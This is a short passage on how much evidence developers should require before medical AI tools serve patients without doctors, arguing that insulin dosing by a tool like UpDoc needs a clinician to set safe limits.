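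When a patient has no doctor to interpret laboratory results, a plain explanation is more valuable, but there is also no doctor who might notice a dangerous value. The developer should then require stronger evidence that the model tells patients when they need urgent care, and can require less evidence about its writing style.

The case for lower standards is weakest for insulin. Someone waiting three months for an appointment may have high blood sugar the whole time, which does damage slowly, but a large insulin overdose can kill overnight. A tool like UpDoc needs a clinician to set the plan, so it can't serve people who have no access to one. It could, however, let one clinician look after many more patients. For people without a local doctor, a remote clinician who sets safe dose limits would be better than a model that chooses doses alone.
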